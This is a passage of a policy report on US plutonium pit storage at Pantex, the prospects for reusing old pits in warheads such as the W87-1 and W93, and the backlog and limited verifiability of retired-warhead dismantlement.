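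The current design puts storage underground, south of the production area, with a corkscrew ramp leading down from a loading building. In July 2026 the NNSA concluded that the project would not significantly affect the environment, which removed one obstacle to building it. NNSA's *Finding of No Significant Impact for the Environmental Assessment* (2026) also warns that Pantex will soon need more storage capacity than it has, but gives no completion date for the project. The new building will have the same exemptions from nuclear safety rules as the existing ones.

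Pantex keeps many pits on their sides in dense racks intended for long-term storage. Workers can retrieve a pit more easily from a single layer of drums, but that arrangement takes up more space, so if capacity becomes tight, the plant may have to choose between storing more pits and keeping them accessible. An underground facility next to the production area would make it easier to move pits for inspection or reuse.

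### How much this says about reuse

The pits' storage history is moderately encouraging for reuse. Most have been in inert gas for about two decades, and those in unsealed containers were at least kept in climate-controlled rooms. Neither the Safety Board's review nor the NNSA's reply reported a pit that had corroded through in storage.

A pit can be safe to store and still be unfit for a warhead. The Safety Board worries about a shell that breaks and releases plutonium, but a weapon designer might reject a pit for much milder damage, such as corrosion that has marked the surface without breaking through. The laboratories seem to recognize the difference, because they told the NNSA that sealed inserts offer the best assurance of a pit's "pedigree," which covers more than whether it leaks.

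Accurate records also matter, because a pit's history helps to show whether it is fit for use. In March 2026, technicians at Pantex opened a container and found that the component inside had the wrong serial number. Someone had swapped it with another of the same design during an earlier inspection. The plant corrected the mistake. The Safety Board did not specify whether the components were pits, but a similar mix-up between two pits could give one of them the wrong storage history.

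In fiscal 2024, Pantex helped complete the first accepted pit for the W80-4, a refurbished cruise missile warhead, three months early. This shows that an old pit can be accepted for reuse, but it may be weak evidence about the effects of storage. Pantex was also dismantling existing W80 warheads to supply the program, so the pit may have come from one of those and spent little time in a storage drum.

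Better evidence would come from inspecting a random sample of stored pits and publishing how many passed. If inspectors check *n* pits and find no damage, they can be 95 percent confident that no more than about 3/*n* of the group is damaged. That limit would be 5 percent for a sample of 60 and 1 percent for a sample of 300. The NNSA would need separate samples for different designs and storage histories, since pits that spent the 1990s in vented drums might be in worse condition than pits sealed soon after dismantlement. It could probably publish the pass rates without revealing how any pit is built.

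Outsiders may instead get less information. The Safety Board could calculate the rise from 8 to 14 percent only because Pantex gave its staff a classified list of every pit. In July 2026, the Board told Congress that the Energy Department had recently denied eight of its requests for access, in some cases withdrawing access that the Board's staff had long had (DNFSB 2026). The denials covered NNSA safety meetings, among other things, and did not specifically concern pits, but with less access the Board would find it harder to repeat the calculation.

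Storage damage would have to be widespread to rule out reuse as a general policy. If 5 percent of the estimated 8,000 to 9,000 spare pits kept for defense were unusable, the government would lose 400 to 450 pits, as long as inspectors could identify the bad ones. The risk is greater for a warhead that can use only one pit design, because the damaged pits might all be of that design.

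## Whether an old pit can go into a new or refurbished warhead

An old pit can usually go back into the type of warhead it came from, and several current programs depend on this. Moving a pit to a different type is harder, because the weapons laboratories would have to show without a nuclear test that the new combination works. Designers at Livermore think such a move is feasible. The NNSA has said that up to half of the Navy's planned new W93 warheads may contain old pits. It also argues that reusing pits can leave a warhead with a smaller performance margin, fewer security features and a shorter service life.

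Even if all the stored pits were usable, the United States could not quickly turn them into weapons. A warhead needs many other parts, and the NNSA has recently delivered only about 200 refurbished warheads a year.

### What counts as reuse

In the simplest case, a refurbished warhead keeps its own pit or receives one from another warhead of the same type. The W88 Alt 370, an alteration of a Navy warhead, replaces the explosive around the pit but changes little else in the nuclear explosive package. The W80-4 is a refurbished version of the W80 cruise missile warhead, and the B61-12 replaces several older versions of the B61 bomb. NNSA says both rely on reused pits.

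A new warhead could instead use a pit from a different type of warhead. Designers would then have to match the explosive and the secondary to that pit. Workers might also modify the pit first, for instance by adding a fire-resistant outer layer. A modified pit can meet newer safety standards, but it still contains the old plutonium.

Officials use "pit reuse" for all of these cases. The W80-4 and B61-12 show that the laboratories will trust old pits for another 20 or 30 years in the same type of weapon, but they are much weaker evidence that a pit can be moved to a different type.

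### Approving the pit and the warhead

A stored pit needs two approvals before it can enter the stockpile in a new role. Requalification establishes that the individual pit is in good condition and still matches its design. Certification is the laboratories' judgment that a warhead with that kind of pit will work. A pit that passes every inspection still can't be used if no certified warhead can take it.

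Public documents describe requalification only in outline. Pantex does the work. In its 2015 stockpile plan, which Spaulding quotes, the Energy Department expected "pit reacceptance and reuse functions" to supplement new production. The NNSA has not said how many pits Pantex could requalify in a year, a figure that would partly determine how fast the reserve could return to service. Pantex repackaged 200 pits a month in the early 2000s, but moving a pit to a better container is much easier than accepting it for a warhead.

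Without new nuclear tests, certification depends heavily on computer models. The more closely a warhead's design resembles one the laboratories have tested, the less they have to rely on the models.

In 2013 the NNSA preferred a newly made copy of the W87 pit for the W87-1, the planned warhead for land-based missiles, partly because the W87 pit had a strong record in underground tests, according to GAO's *NNSA Should Further Develop Cost, Schedule, and Risk Information* (2020). The agency thought that certifying a reused pit without testing would carry unknown risks. Livermore told GAO in October 2019 that it understood those risks better after later research.

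New pits have a milder version of the same problem. Hruby told the Senate Armed Services Committee that any change in a manufacturing process alters the material's microstructure, so scientists have to check that the result is acceptable (*To Receive Testimony on the Department of Energy*, 2024). Spaulding adds that the NNSA has accepted some changes to the W87-1's pit to make it easier to manufacture. An old pit of the original design might therefore be closer to the tested version than a new one, apart from its age.

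### The W89 and other precedents

The best precedent for using one warhead type's pits in another is the W89, which was being developed for a bomber-launched missile when Rocky Flats closed in 1989. Its designers planned to use pits from the W68, a retired submarine missile warhead. The United States had built 5,250 W68s, so there were plenty of pits. According to Spaulding, workers would have added a fire-resistant metal layer to each pit, and the warhead would have had insensitive high explosive and modern security features.

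Based on accounts published in 1992 and 1994, Spaulding believes the laboratories tested this combination in a full-scale underground explosion. The government canceled the W89 soon afterward. The W68 pits presumably remain in storage and may be the more than 5,000 pits of a single design that Spaulding has described elsewhere.

If the test took place, the laboratories have data on how W68 pits perform with insensitive explosive in a warhead they were not made for. Few other candidates for reuse have this advantage. Spaulding's conclusion that the pits are "proven compatible with modern requirements" goes somewhat too far, because the W89 never entered production, so nobody has shown that Pantex or Los Alamos could modify thousands of pits to a consistent standard.

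The pits are also much older now. The W68 dates from the early 1970s, so its pits were about 20 years old at the time of any W89 test. They would be over 60 when W93 production begins in the mid-2030s and over 90 after 30 years of service. That exceeds the laboratories' 85-year minimum but is within JASON's estimate.

By 2024, according to Spaulding, Los Alamos had restored much of the equipment needed to modify old pits. That equipment is in the same crowded building where the laboratory makes new pits, so a large modification program could slow their production.

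The government considered reuse again in the Reliable Replacement Warhead program of 2004 to 2009. One of the two proposed designs needed a new pit, while the other, for a weapon carried by aircraft, would have used existing pits. The NNSA said at the time that it could modify some older pits to improve their margin and reliability. Congress ended the program's funding before the laboratories had to certify either design.

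In 2012 the NNSA and the Nuclear Weapons Council planned a series of "interoperable" warheads that would work on both land-based and submarine missiles. These would have used existing primary and secondary designs in combinations the United States had never tested. The Council suspended the first one in 2014, partly because of its cost, and it later became the W87-1, which does not have to fit both kinds of missile.

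Livermore produced three studies of pit reuse between 2013 and 2015, all of which found it viable. In 2015 it also reported a significant advance in its ability to model a warhead with a reused pit. JASON also considered reuse technically feasible that year. But GAO reports that JASON questioned the principles for evaluating such warheads and found it unclear how the laboratories would certify them. In 2019 JASON warned against moving the stockpile away from the designs that underground tests had supported.

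These findings are compatible, because Livermore's designers may well be able to build a working warhead with a reused pit while outsiders reasonably doubt that anyone could show convincingly that it works without a test. The public can't judge how serious the doubt is, because GAO had to leave the reuse options and the study results out of its unclassified report.

### The NNSA's case against wider reuse

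Congress had asked the NNSA to estimate how many years reuse could postpone the need for new pits. The agency's 2021 contingency report gave no number. It did explain how each warhead program then under way depended on old or new pits:

| Program | Planned pit | Planned service life | The NNSA's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| B61-12 bomb | Old | 20 years | The bombs should retire before their pits reach 80. Los Alamos has also improved the margin. |
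| W88 Alt 370 | Old | Not given | Los Alamos knows the design well and will reassess it every year. |
| W80-4 cruise missile warhead | Old | 30 years | Some pits will pass 80 near the end. Livermore has improved the primary's performance. |
| W87-1 land-based missile warhead | New | 30 years | Old pits could mean a shorter life and fewer security features. |
| W93 submarine missile warhead | New, or old from another type | 30 years | Depending on old pits would restrict the design and shorten its life. |

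Late pit factories could therefore delay the W87-1 and W93, but not the other three.

The NNSA's most specific objection concerns insensitive high explosive. It is less powerful for its weight and volume than conventional high explosive, so a designer can't always substitute one for the other around the same pit. The NNSA acknowledged that reuse with insensitive explosive is possible, but wrote that performance margins "can be low without removing some of the required security features." With some old pits, the government might have to choose among better protection against accidents, better protection against misuse, and a comfortable performance margin.

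For the W87-1, the Air Force requires an explosive that resists fire and impact at least as well as insensitive high explosive, and the warhead must fit inside a reentry vehicle of limited size. The NNSA told Congress in 2019 that a reused pit would not allow the same safety and security improvements as a new one. A reused pit would also leave less margin and more uncertainty about performance.

The second objection is that reused pits would be very old by the time their warheads retired. The NNSA might have to accept a shorter service life for those warheads and refurbish them again sooner, which would use up production capacity later. This objection is weaker for the W87-1 than for the W80-4, because the NNSA has already accepted pits for the W80-4 that will be over 80 years old when it retires.

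The NNSA warned that using old pits only in the hedge might cause operational and logistical difficulties, because the military would have to maintain two versions of the same warhead. The hedge would also consist of the warheads in which the laboratories had least confidence. On the other hand, if the new pits turned out to have a manufacturing defect, a backup with pits from a different factory would be useful.

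### How designers could recover the lost margin

Spaulding thinks the laboratories could make up for a weaker primary by adding boost gas, using a different explosive or modifying the secondary. They have already improved the primaries of the B61-12 and W80-4, which shows that a warhead with an old pit does not have to be inferior.

A newer insensitive explosive developed at Livermore may help most. It reportedly performs almost as well as conventional explosives, and Livermore plans to use it in the W87-1. If it takes up less space and adds less weight, more old pits could fit in a modern warhead. The NNSA would still have to certify each combination.

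The Navy could avoid the trade-off by keeping conventional explosive, which its present warheads use. The United States made many more pits for conventional explosive than for insensitive explosive, so the W93's designers would have more old pits to choose from. But the NNSA and the Pentagon would have to give up one of the improvements they want in the new warhead.

Each remedy has a drawback. Extra boost gas works only once, and its tritium needs regular replacement because it has a half-life of about 12 years. A new explosive or an altered secondary may be easy to justify alone, but making all of these changes at once would move away from the tested designs, which JASON warned against.

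The government can also relax the requirements. The NNSA has considered giving the W87-1 an additional safeguard called multipoint safety, a requirement set by the agency rather than the Air Force. In December 2019 senior officials told GAO that they expected to recommend a design with only the minimum safety and security features, so the NNSA was willing to give up some improvements to limit cost and risk. Whether it should give up others to avoid making new pits is both a policy and a technical choice.

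### Old pits in the W93

The plan to use old pits in the W93 emerged at a Senate hearing in April 2024, where Hruby said that up to half of the warheads would use recycled pits, according to the Los Alamos Study Group's *Los Alamos to make plutonium cores ("pits") for new ICBM* (2024). But in the W93 passage of their official written statement, *Testimony of Secretary of Energy Jennifer M. Granholm* (2024), Granholm and Hruby wrote only that the warhead "will have new pits produced at Savannah River."

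Other accounts from the same week support the Study Group. In *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby Remarks at Strategic Weapons in the 21st Century*, Hruby (2024) said the Savannah River plant needed to reach its production rate by about 2035 to supply pits for the "latter half" of the W93s. Exchange Monitor's *Savannah River's first plutonium pit mission* (2024) reported that the plant would make at least half of the W93's pits because it would not be ready in time to make them all.

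So the NNSA turned to old pits because the factory would be late, not because it had come to prefer them. It evidently thought they were good enough for a large share of the warheads of a new type. That judgment is the strongest official support so far for wider reuse, and it weakens the agency's argument that new warheads need new pits, at least for the W93.

The share of old pits could now be larger because construction at Savannah River may not finish until September 2035. If W93 production starts in the mid-2030s as planned, more than half of the warheads may need old pits unless Los Alamos supplies some new ones. In 2024 the Nuclear Weapons Council wanted the first W93 even sooner, which would lengthen the gap between the start of W93 production and the end of construction at Savannah River.

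The NNSA has not said which old pits it would use. In 2021 it wrote that all existing pits for submarine-launched missiles were already in use, so a reused pit would have to come from another weapon system. It must have meant only pits of the types now in service, since the W68 was also a submarine missile warhead. Spaulding thinks the present plans probably draw on the W89 work and that W68 pits are a good candidate. If those pits are used, a large part of the W93 force would depend on some of the oldest pits in the reserve.

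### Old pits in the W87-1

The evidence on the W87-1 is weaker. Los Alamos Study Group's *Multi-year delays in plutonium "pit" production at Los Alamos* (2025) reported that the NNSA now intended to build some of these warheads with recycled pits, because Los Alamos would not make enough new ones in time. The group attributed this to an unnamed "highly-reliable source" and cited no official document confirming the change.

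The report is plausible, because reuse was already the NNSA's main fallback. In 2018 the agency told Congress that the W87-1 could deploy with a reused pit if necessary. GAO found in 2020 that the NNSA's first idea was to build some W87-1s with old pits and replace those pits when new ones became available. Pantex would then have to open the same warheads twice, which would probably delay the end of production and take staff and space from other programs. The NNSA had not estimated the cost of the second round of work. It later suggested other options, including leaving the old pits in place and assigning those warheads to the hedge, building W87-1s over a longer period, or building fewer of them.

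The Study Group concluded from documents it obtained under the Freedom of Information Act that the recycled pits would come from existing W87-0 warheads. This makes technical sense because the W87-1's primary closely follows the W87-0's, so these pits would be much easier to certify than pits from an unrelated type. Rocky Flats made the W87-0 pits near the end of its operation, and they already have fire-resistant shells.

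But the NNSA would have to take apart a serviceable warhead for each W87-1 it built this way. A calculation shows how this would affect the force. Garwin and von Hippel put the planned production at 800 W87-1s, although the government had not settled the number when GAO reviewed the program. Suppose Los Alamos makes 30 pits a year from 2028 through 2038, the last year of production in the schedule that GAO saw:

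| | Warheads |
|---|---|
| W87-1s with new pits (11 years at 30 a year) | 330 |
| Remaining W87-1s needed to reach 800 | 470 |
| W87-0s now available, by the Study Group's count | About 534 |
| W87-0s left after supplying 470 pits | About 64 |
| Total W87-0s and W87-1s, with or without this reuse | About 864 |

Reusing W87-0 pits would let the NNSA produce W87-1s on schedule without increasing the total number of warheads. There would still be enough warheads to put two on each of 400 missiles, but far fewer than the 1,300-plus the country would have if it made 800 new pits and kept every W87-0. If Los Alamos makes new pits at the higher rates the NNSA proposed in February 2026, the NNSA may not need old pits for long.

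Greg Mello of the Study Group asks why the NNSA does not use W87-0 pits in all W87-1s, if they are good enough for some, or keep the W87-0s instead. For a force with one warhead per missile, this is a strong argument. The W87-0 already has insensitive explosive, and the Air Force is giving it a new fuze. A supporter of the W87-1 could answer that it will have newer parts throughout and that building it will give the weapons complex practice, but neither benefit requires a new pit.

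The Study Group also says the NNSA estimated in 2022 that recycled pits for the W87-1 would cost less than 1 percent as much as new ones. That comparison excluded the cost of building the pit factories. It must also exclude most of the cost of certification, or assume that W87-0 pits need very little certification. GAO estimates the cost of making the new pits at $300 million to $750 million, and 1 percent of that is only $3 million to $7.5 million. In 2013 the NNSA expected certification to cost $180 million to $215 million for a reused pit that met the minimum requirements, compared with $165 million for a new W87 pit.

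New pits would cost $465 million to $915 million to produce and certify. Reused pits would cost between a fifth and a half as much, nearly all of it for certification. This comparison is rough, because the estimates are from different years and the 2013 reuse options may not have involved W87-0 pits, but reuse is clearly cheaper. The savings would be far greater if reuse allowed the government to do without one of the factories.

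### Other programs that use old pits

The B61-13, a higher-yield version of the B61-12, almost certainly uses old pits too. The NNSA decided to make it by modifying some B61-12s at the end of their production run, and to build that many fewer B61-12s. By September 2026, the Y-12 plant had completed all the canned subassemblies for the B61-13, seven months ahead of schedule, according to NNSA (2026).

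A planned nuclear cruise missile for Navy ships and submarines may be the next weapon to reuse old pits. Congress wants it to be operational by the end of fiscal 2034, before Savannah River is likely to produce pits. Leone (2024), in *Sea-launched cruise missile is NNSA unfunded priority*, reported that the NNSA might choose a warhead other than the W80-4. Whichever it chooses, old pits look like the easiest way to meet the deadline, because the government has already assigned Los Alamos's new pits to the W87-1.

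### How much production the reserve could replace

Spaulding puts the strategic reserve at 4,000 to 5,000 pits. A factory making 80 pits a year would need 50 to 62 years to produce that many. If the government keeps 8,000 to 9,000 spare pits for defense, as the plutonium accounts suggest, the same factory would need 100 to 112 years to produce them.

This exaggerates the value of the reserve, because old pits have less life left than new ones. If the reserve pits are 50 years old on average and pits last 85 years, they have an average of 35 years left, or about two fifths of the life of a new pit. The 4,000 to 5,000 pits would then provide as many years of service as about 1,650 to 2,050 new pits, or 21 to 26 years of production. If pits last 100 years, the reserve would equal 25 to 31 years of production.

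Even on these assumptions, the reserve could replace two or three decades of factory output. The main uncertainty is how many pits suit a warhead the military wants. A reserve made up largely of one design could supply thousands of warheads if the laboratories certify that design for a new role, but otherwise very few.

### How quickly stored pits could return to weapons

The rate at which Pantex can assemble warheads would limit how quickly the reserve could be turned into weapons. Hruby said in April 2024 that the NNSA had delivered more than 200 modernized weapons in the previous year, the most since the end of the Cold War, and expected a similar rate for at least a decade. At 200 a year, Pantex would need 20 to 25 years to put 4,000 to 5,000 stored pits into warheads, even if it did nothing else.

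Pantex could take on extra warheads only by displacing some of its other work. The W80-4, W87-1 and W93 are waiting to enter production, according to NNSA's *Fiscal Year 2025 Stockpile Stewardship and Management Plan* (2024), and routine inspections use the same bays and cells. When the NNSA added the B61-13, it reduced the number of B61-12s.

The plant could probably handle more warheads in an emergency. It took apart 1,000 to 2,000 a year in the 1990s, so the present rate reflects staffing and demand as well as physical space. In fiscal 2024 it delivered more than its plan required, according to NNSA (2024). But assembling a warhead, unlike dismantling one, requires a full set of new parts.

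Secondaries may be easier to supply than pits. The NNSA has kept many canned subassemblies from dismantled warheads, and Y-12 has continued to produce them since the Cold War. GAO thought in 2020 that the plant could probably make enough for the W87-1 even if its new uranium facility was late. By 2024 the NNSA did not expect the facility to begin operating until October 2031, and until then Y-12 has to rely on deteriorating buildings.

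Other parts could delay production for longer. In November 2026, the NNSA regained the ability to make a specialized weapon material after 20 years without it, according to its *U.S. Restores Key Nuclear Weapons Manufacturing Capability After 20 Years* (2026). The country had also stopped making radiation cases, which enclose the primary and secondary, at the end of the Cold War. Hruby described the remaining capability as limited, labor-intensive and wasteful of material. The Energy Department still used a World War II-era rolling mill to make depleted uranium parts.

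Explosives are a smaller concern. Spaulding reports that a Pantex plant for making advanced explosives began full production in 2019 and had exceeded Cold War output by 2023. The NNSA wanted a larger facility but gave it and a new tritium-handling plant low priority in its fiscal 2025 budget. A big increase in the number of warheads would strain supplies of both explosives and tritium. Missile warheads also need reentry vehicles, and the W87-1 and W93 each require a new one. The first flight test of the W87-1's vehicle failed in 2022, although a later test apparently succeeded.

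Design and certification would cause the longest delay for an unfamiliar combination of pit and warhead. The NNSA restarted the W87-1 program in January 2019 and in 2024 expected the first warhead in fiscal 2031 or 2032, at least 11 years after the restart. The W93 has a similar timetable. The B61-13 took much less time because it is a modified version of a bomb already in production. The government announced it in October 2023 and planned to complete the first one in fiscal 2026.

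These examples suggest that the first extra warheads might be ready in roughly three years if the United States decided to build more of a type that Pantex was already producing and had suitable pits. If Pantex could work on 200 warheads a year and then used half of that capacity for the extra ones, it could add about 700 within ten years of the decision. Warheads that combined an old pit with a new design would probably not be ready in that time. A national emergency could shorten both timetables, especially if the government accepted less testing or fewer safety features.

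A president who wanted more deployed warheads soon would turn to existing warheads before stored pits. The military could put warheads from the hedge on missiles that now carry fewer than they can hold. The Los Alamos Study Group notes that adding W78s to half of the Minuteman III force could double the number of warheads on land-based missiles, though it would reduce the missiles' range somewhat. The NNSA could also return some retired warheads to service before Pantex takes them apart. Stored pits would matter more in a buildup lasting decades, once the country had deployed all those warheads and needed to build more.

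## The queue of retired warheads and why no one outside can verify it

At the last official count, about 2,000 retired US warheads were waiting for dismantlement. Pantex took apart only 69 in fiscal 2023, the fewest in any year since at least 1994. At the average rate for fiscal 2021 through 2023, clearing the queue would take about 15 years.

Other governments cannot check these figures. No treaty has let inspectors follow a US warhead through dismantlement, and the United States publishes its totals only in some years. Scientists have developed ways to confirm that a closed container holds weapon plutonium without revealing a pit's design, but no agreement has applied these methods to the pits at Pantex.

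### Where the warheads wait and how many there are

Retired warheads wait at military depots and in the Zone 4 magazines at Pantex. The largest depot is an underground complex at Kirtland Air Force Base, near Albuquerque, New Mexico. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the Kirtland complex holds far more nuclear weapons than any other US site, and that most of them are retired.

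The military has its own reasons to want retired warheads dismantled. In 2011 the Navy asked the NNSA to speed up dismantling of the W76-0, a retired submarine warhead, to 100 a year. According to GAO, this saved the Navy about $190 million in new storage buildings.

The Department of Energy describes a retired warhead as "not functional," although the NNSA returns some of them to the stockpile.

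The department gave the same figure, about 2,000, for September 2020 and September 2023, although Pantex dismantled 405 warheads in between. Both figures can be tested by subtracting dismantlements from an earlier figure, since each dismantlement should reduce the number of intact warheads by one unless Pantex also assembles new ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *After Trump Secrecy, Biden Administration Restores US Nuclear Weapons Transparency* used this method for 2020, starting from the figure of about 2,500 that Secretary of State John Kerry gave for September 2014. The last row below extends the calculation to 2023.

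| End of September | Stockpile | Queue, official figure | Queue, by subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 4,717 | About 2,500 | 2,500 (starting point) |
| 2020 | 3,750 | About 2,000 | 2,035 |
| 2023 | 3,748 | About 2,000 | 1,632 |

Generous rounding could explain the gap in 2023. A queue that shrank from 2,200 to 1,800 would be "approximately 2,000" both times. The department may also count some old bombs as dismantled when Pantex takes them apart and reuses their nuclear components in refurbished bombs. In that case the stockpile would gain warheads that never came from the queue.

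Kristensen and colleagues estimated the queue at 1,342 warheads in February 2026. To reach that number from 2,000, Pantex would have had to dismantle more than 270 warheads a year after September 2023, about four times its rate in fiscal 2023. Starting from 1,632, it would have needed to dismantle about 120 a year, which is more plausible. But the estimate is also close to the 1,336 that the Federation of American Scientists had published before the 2024 release, which showed that the official figure was about 50 percent higher.

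A reasonable range for early 2026 is therefore 1,300 to 1,900. The government does not seem to have published a newer count. In March 2026, NNSA's web page *The U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* still gave the 2023 stockpile total.

### Why dismantlement slowed and how long the queue could last

The biggest drop came in 1999, when Pantex dismantled 206 warheads, compared with 1,062 the year before. The rate recovered somewhat in the late 2000s and then fell again:

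| Fiscal years | Average number dismantled a year |
|---|---|
| 1994–1998 | 1,077 |
| 1999–2006 | 227 |
| 2007–2008 | 597 |
| 2009–2018 | 282 |
| 2019–2023 | 175 |

GAO's 2014 audit explains the first drop. In 1999 Pantex adopted Seamless Safety for the 21st Century, a stricter process for analyzing the hazards of each step. It made work on a single warhead more efficient but led the plant to stop dismantling several warheads in the same room. In the 1990s, technicians had worked on as many as four W68s at once in a bay, or three in a cell.

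The mix of weapons also changed. Many of the weapons dismantled in the 1990s were small and relatively simple, such as nuclear artillery shells, while later work included large strategic bombs. Pantex compares the work involved by estimating how many hours each type takes. Because some types take longer, a year with fewer dismantlements can involve as much work as a year with more.

Safety rules cannot explain all of the recent decline, because Pantex dismantled 648 warheads in 2008 under the new process. The plant also did not run out of retired warheads, although some may not have been released for dismantlement. The NNSA reported that Pantex completed 112 percent of its dismantlement baseline both in 2012, when it dismantled 308 warheads, and in fiscal 2023. If the baseline counts warheads, the fiscal 2023 plan called for only about 62.

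The low number in 2023 seems to reflect priorities as much as delays. Dismantlement competes with refurbishment for technicians and rooms, and the NNSA plans it partly around the components other programs need.

The program is also small. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *FY 2027 Defense Budget Request Briefing Book Fact Sheet* (2026) lists its budget as $82 million in fiscal 2026 and the request for 2027 as $91 million. That request is about 0.33 percent of the $27.4 billion total in the Department of Energy's *Weapons Activities FY 2027 Congressional Justification*.

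How long the queue lasts depends mainly on which year's rate Pantex can sustain:

| Rate | Warheads a year | Years to clear 2,000 | Years to clear 1,342 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2023 | 69 | 29 | 19 |
| Average for 2021–2023 | 135 | 15 | 10 |
| Average for 2014–2023 | 214 | 9 | 6 |
| Fiscal 2008 | 648 | 3 | 2 |

These times assume that no more warheads are added to the queue. Kristensen and colleagues expect the military to retire several hundred before 2030. At 135 dismantlements a year, every 100 additional warheads would add about nine months.

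SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, found in 2026 that the number of nuclear weapons dismantled each year appeared to be decreasing worldwide, too. It also found that the world's total number of nuclear weapons was falling only because the United States and Russia were dismantling retired ones.

### What GAO found in 2014

In 2006 the NNSA set a goal to dismantle all warheads retired before fiscal 2009 by the end of fiscal 2022, because it wanted to show Congress that it had a plan. GAO compared the goal with the NNSA's draft schedule of March 2013 and concluded that the agency would probably miss it. GAO also concluded that the agency's way of measuring progress could be misleading.

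One problem was that nobody recorded a warhead's retirement date when Pantex dismantled it. The NNSA knew how many warheads of each type the military had retired before fiscal 2009, but it counted any dismantled warhead of those types toward the goal, even one retired later.

An NNSA official thought workers were unlikely to choose a recently retired warhead while others of the same type that had been retired earlier were available. But there could be good reasons to do so, such as a faulty component found only in the more recently retired group. Military depots could track retired warheads by date, so the information was missing because of practice rather than a technical limit.

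The NNSA also planned to return to the stockpile about 9 percent of the older retired warheads, which it had publicly promised to eliminate, and count them as equivalent dismantlements. The plan was partly meant to avoid the cost of rebuilding warheads taken apart for inspection.

A larger obstacle was managed retirement, the category of retired warheads that Pantex may not dismantle without further approval. GAO found three types there:

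| Warhead | Retired in fiscal | Why the government was keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| W84 | 2006 | Candidate for a new cruise missile |
| W80-1 | 2007 | Candidate for the same missile |
| W76-0 | 2004–2012 | Backup in case its refurbished version had problems |

The NNSA had not scheduled any W84s for dismantlement. One official said the laboratories might want to keep them indefinitely because of their modern features, even if the new missile used another warhead. The W76-0s were to be kept until the refurbishment was "satisfactorily established," but Defense Department officials told GAO they had no formal criteria for deciding when that was.

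The government eventually chose the W80 for the missile, and by 2024 the NNSA had finished its planned dismantlement of W84s. According to Kristensen and colleagues, eliminating all 400 or so W84s took about 15 years.

#### Warheads removed under New START

New START, the US-Russian treaty signed in 2010, required each country to reduce its deployed strategic warheads to 1,550 by 2018. Defense Department officials told GAO that the United States would meet the limit by moving warheads into the hedge, without significantly shrinking the stockpile. They did not expect to retire the extra warheads until the NNSA had new plutonium and uranium facilities operating, in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

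Pantex therefore had no schedule for dismantling them. GAO worried that the plant would run short of dismantlement work in the mid-2020s and lose qualified staff, because technicians lose certification for a warhead type after a year without working on it.

The forecast was partly wrong. The stockpile fell by 895 warheads between 2014 and 2017, which gave Pantex plenty to dismantle. But linking retirements to new factories can keep a treaty reduction reversible for decades. The Energy Department now expects to complete the uranium facility in January 2032, nearly six years after the end of New START, at a cost of $10.35 billion.

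#### Secondaries kept back

Of the secondaries the NNSA was keeping, two types were options for refurbishing the W78 and four were options for the new cruise missile. Technicians had not opened some types for many years, and the laboratories recommended checking their condition and dropping any that were unfit. NNSA officials told GAO they had no plans to do that.

Keeping the secondaries made it harder for the Y-12 plant to plan, since it needs two to three years to prepare for disassembly work. GAO did not expect an immediate shortage of uranium. Disassembly through fiscal 2020 would supply enough for naval reactors and other outside users until 2032, but after that Y-12 would need more secondaries to take apart.

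#### The cost of going faster

In 2011 the Vice President's office asked whether the NNSA could finish dismantling the older warheads by 2018. The agency estimated it would need another $212 million. Finishing by 2020 would take $265 million, spread over more years. Congress provided no extra money for either plan in 2012 or 2013. By the time of the audit, officials thought they could not meet the 2018 date without disrupting other work.

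### How the goal ended

GAO recommended that NNSA clarify the goal and consider extending it. According to GAO, NNSA's fiscal 2018 budget request, released in May 2017, changed the goal to dismantling as many warheads as had been in retirement at the end of fiscal 2008. It also made the deadline a year earlier, at the end of fiscal 2021. The new wording was more accurate, but it no longer required Pantex to dismantle any particular warhead.

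According to Kristensen and colleagues, the Energy Department reported in April 2023 that it had been on pace to finish by the end of fiscal 2022 until the pandemic delayed "a small number" of the warheads. So the agency missed both the earlier deadline and the original one.

Published totals support the claim that Pantex came close to dismantling all the warheads in the queue at the end of fiscal 2008. Working backward from Kerry's figure gives a queue of about 3,800 warheads at that time. Pantex dismantled 3,627 over the next 14 years, roughly 180 short. Warheads that the NNSA returned to the stockpile and counted as equivalent dismantlements might explain part of the difference.

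Meeting the goal would still have left warheads in the queue. The stockpile shrank by another 1,525 warheads between September 2008 and September 2023, so most of the warheads now waiting probably retired after the cutoff or took the place of warheads that did.

### Why outsiders have to trust the figures

GAO auditors, who work outside the NNSA, have checked its work by examining classified records, testing the data for errors and watching technicians dismantle several types of warhead at Pantex. This gives Congress some assurance, but another country would still have to rely on one US government agency's audit of another.

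US-Russian treaties focused on missiles, bombers and the warheads deployed on them. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles required both countries to destroy the missiles under inspection but let them first remove and keep the nuclear devices. New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Arsenal and Missile Types*.

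New START inspectors could visit a base, choose a missile and count the covered warheads on it, but they could not follow a warhead after the military removed it from the missile. The treaty also counted each bomber as one warhead, regardless of how many bombs were stored at its base. The two countries carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,017 notifications before Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, but none of these confirmed that either side had dismantled a warhead.

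Even those inspections lost their legal basis when New START expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Knox (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits*, warned that both countries could then deploy hundreds more weapons within weeks and roughly double their deployed forces within a few years. The added weapons would come from the stockpile at first, but a country worried about a longer buildup would also want to know what happened to the retired warheads.

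#### Publication depends on each administration

The US government classifies the size of its stockpile and the number of warheads it dismantles as "Formerly Restricted Data" under the Atomic Energy Act. Despite the name, this information is still secret. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the information never becomes public automatically, and the Energy and Defense Departments must both agree to release it.

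In May 2010 the government announced that the stockpile had contained 5,113 warheads in September 2009. Its fact sheet, *Increasing Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2010), presented the disclosure as a step toward a later treaty covering all nuclear weapons, including those not deployed. No such treaty followed, and the government has since published stockpile figures irregularly.

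News reports described later disclosures as annual, but an Energy Department official said it was not policy to release the numbers automatically. The official credited a petition for the release of the 2015 figures, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Updated Nuclear Stockpile Figures Declassified*.

The Trump administration refused a similar request in April 2019. Aftergood (2019) reported in *Pentagon Blocks Declassification of 2018 Nuclear Stockpile* that the Energy Department conveyed the refusal but the Defense Department had made the decision. The administration also withheld the fiscal 2020 totals (Federation of American Scientists, *Trump Administration Again Refuses To Disclose Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Size*).

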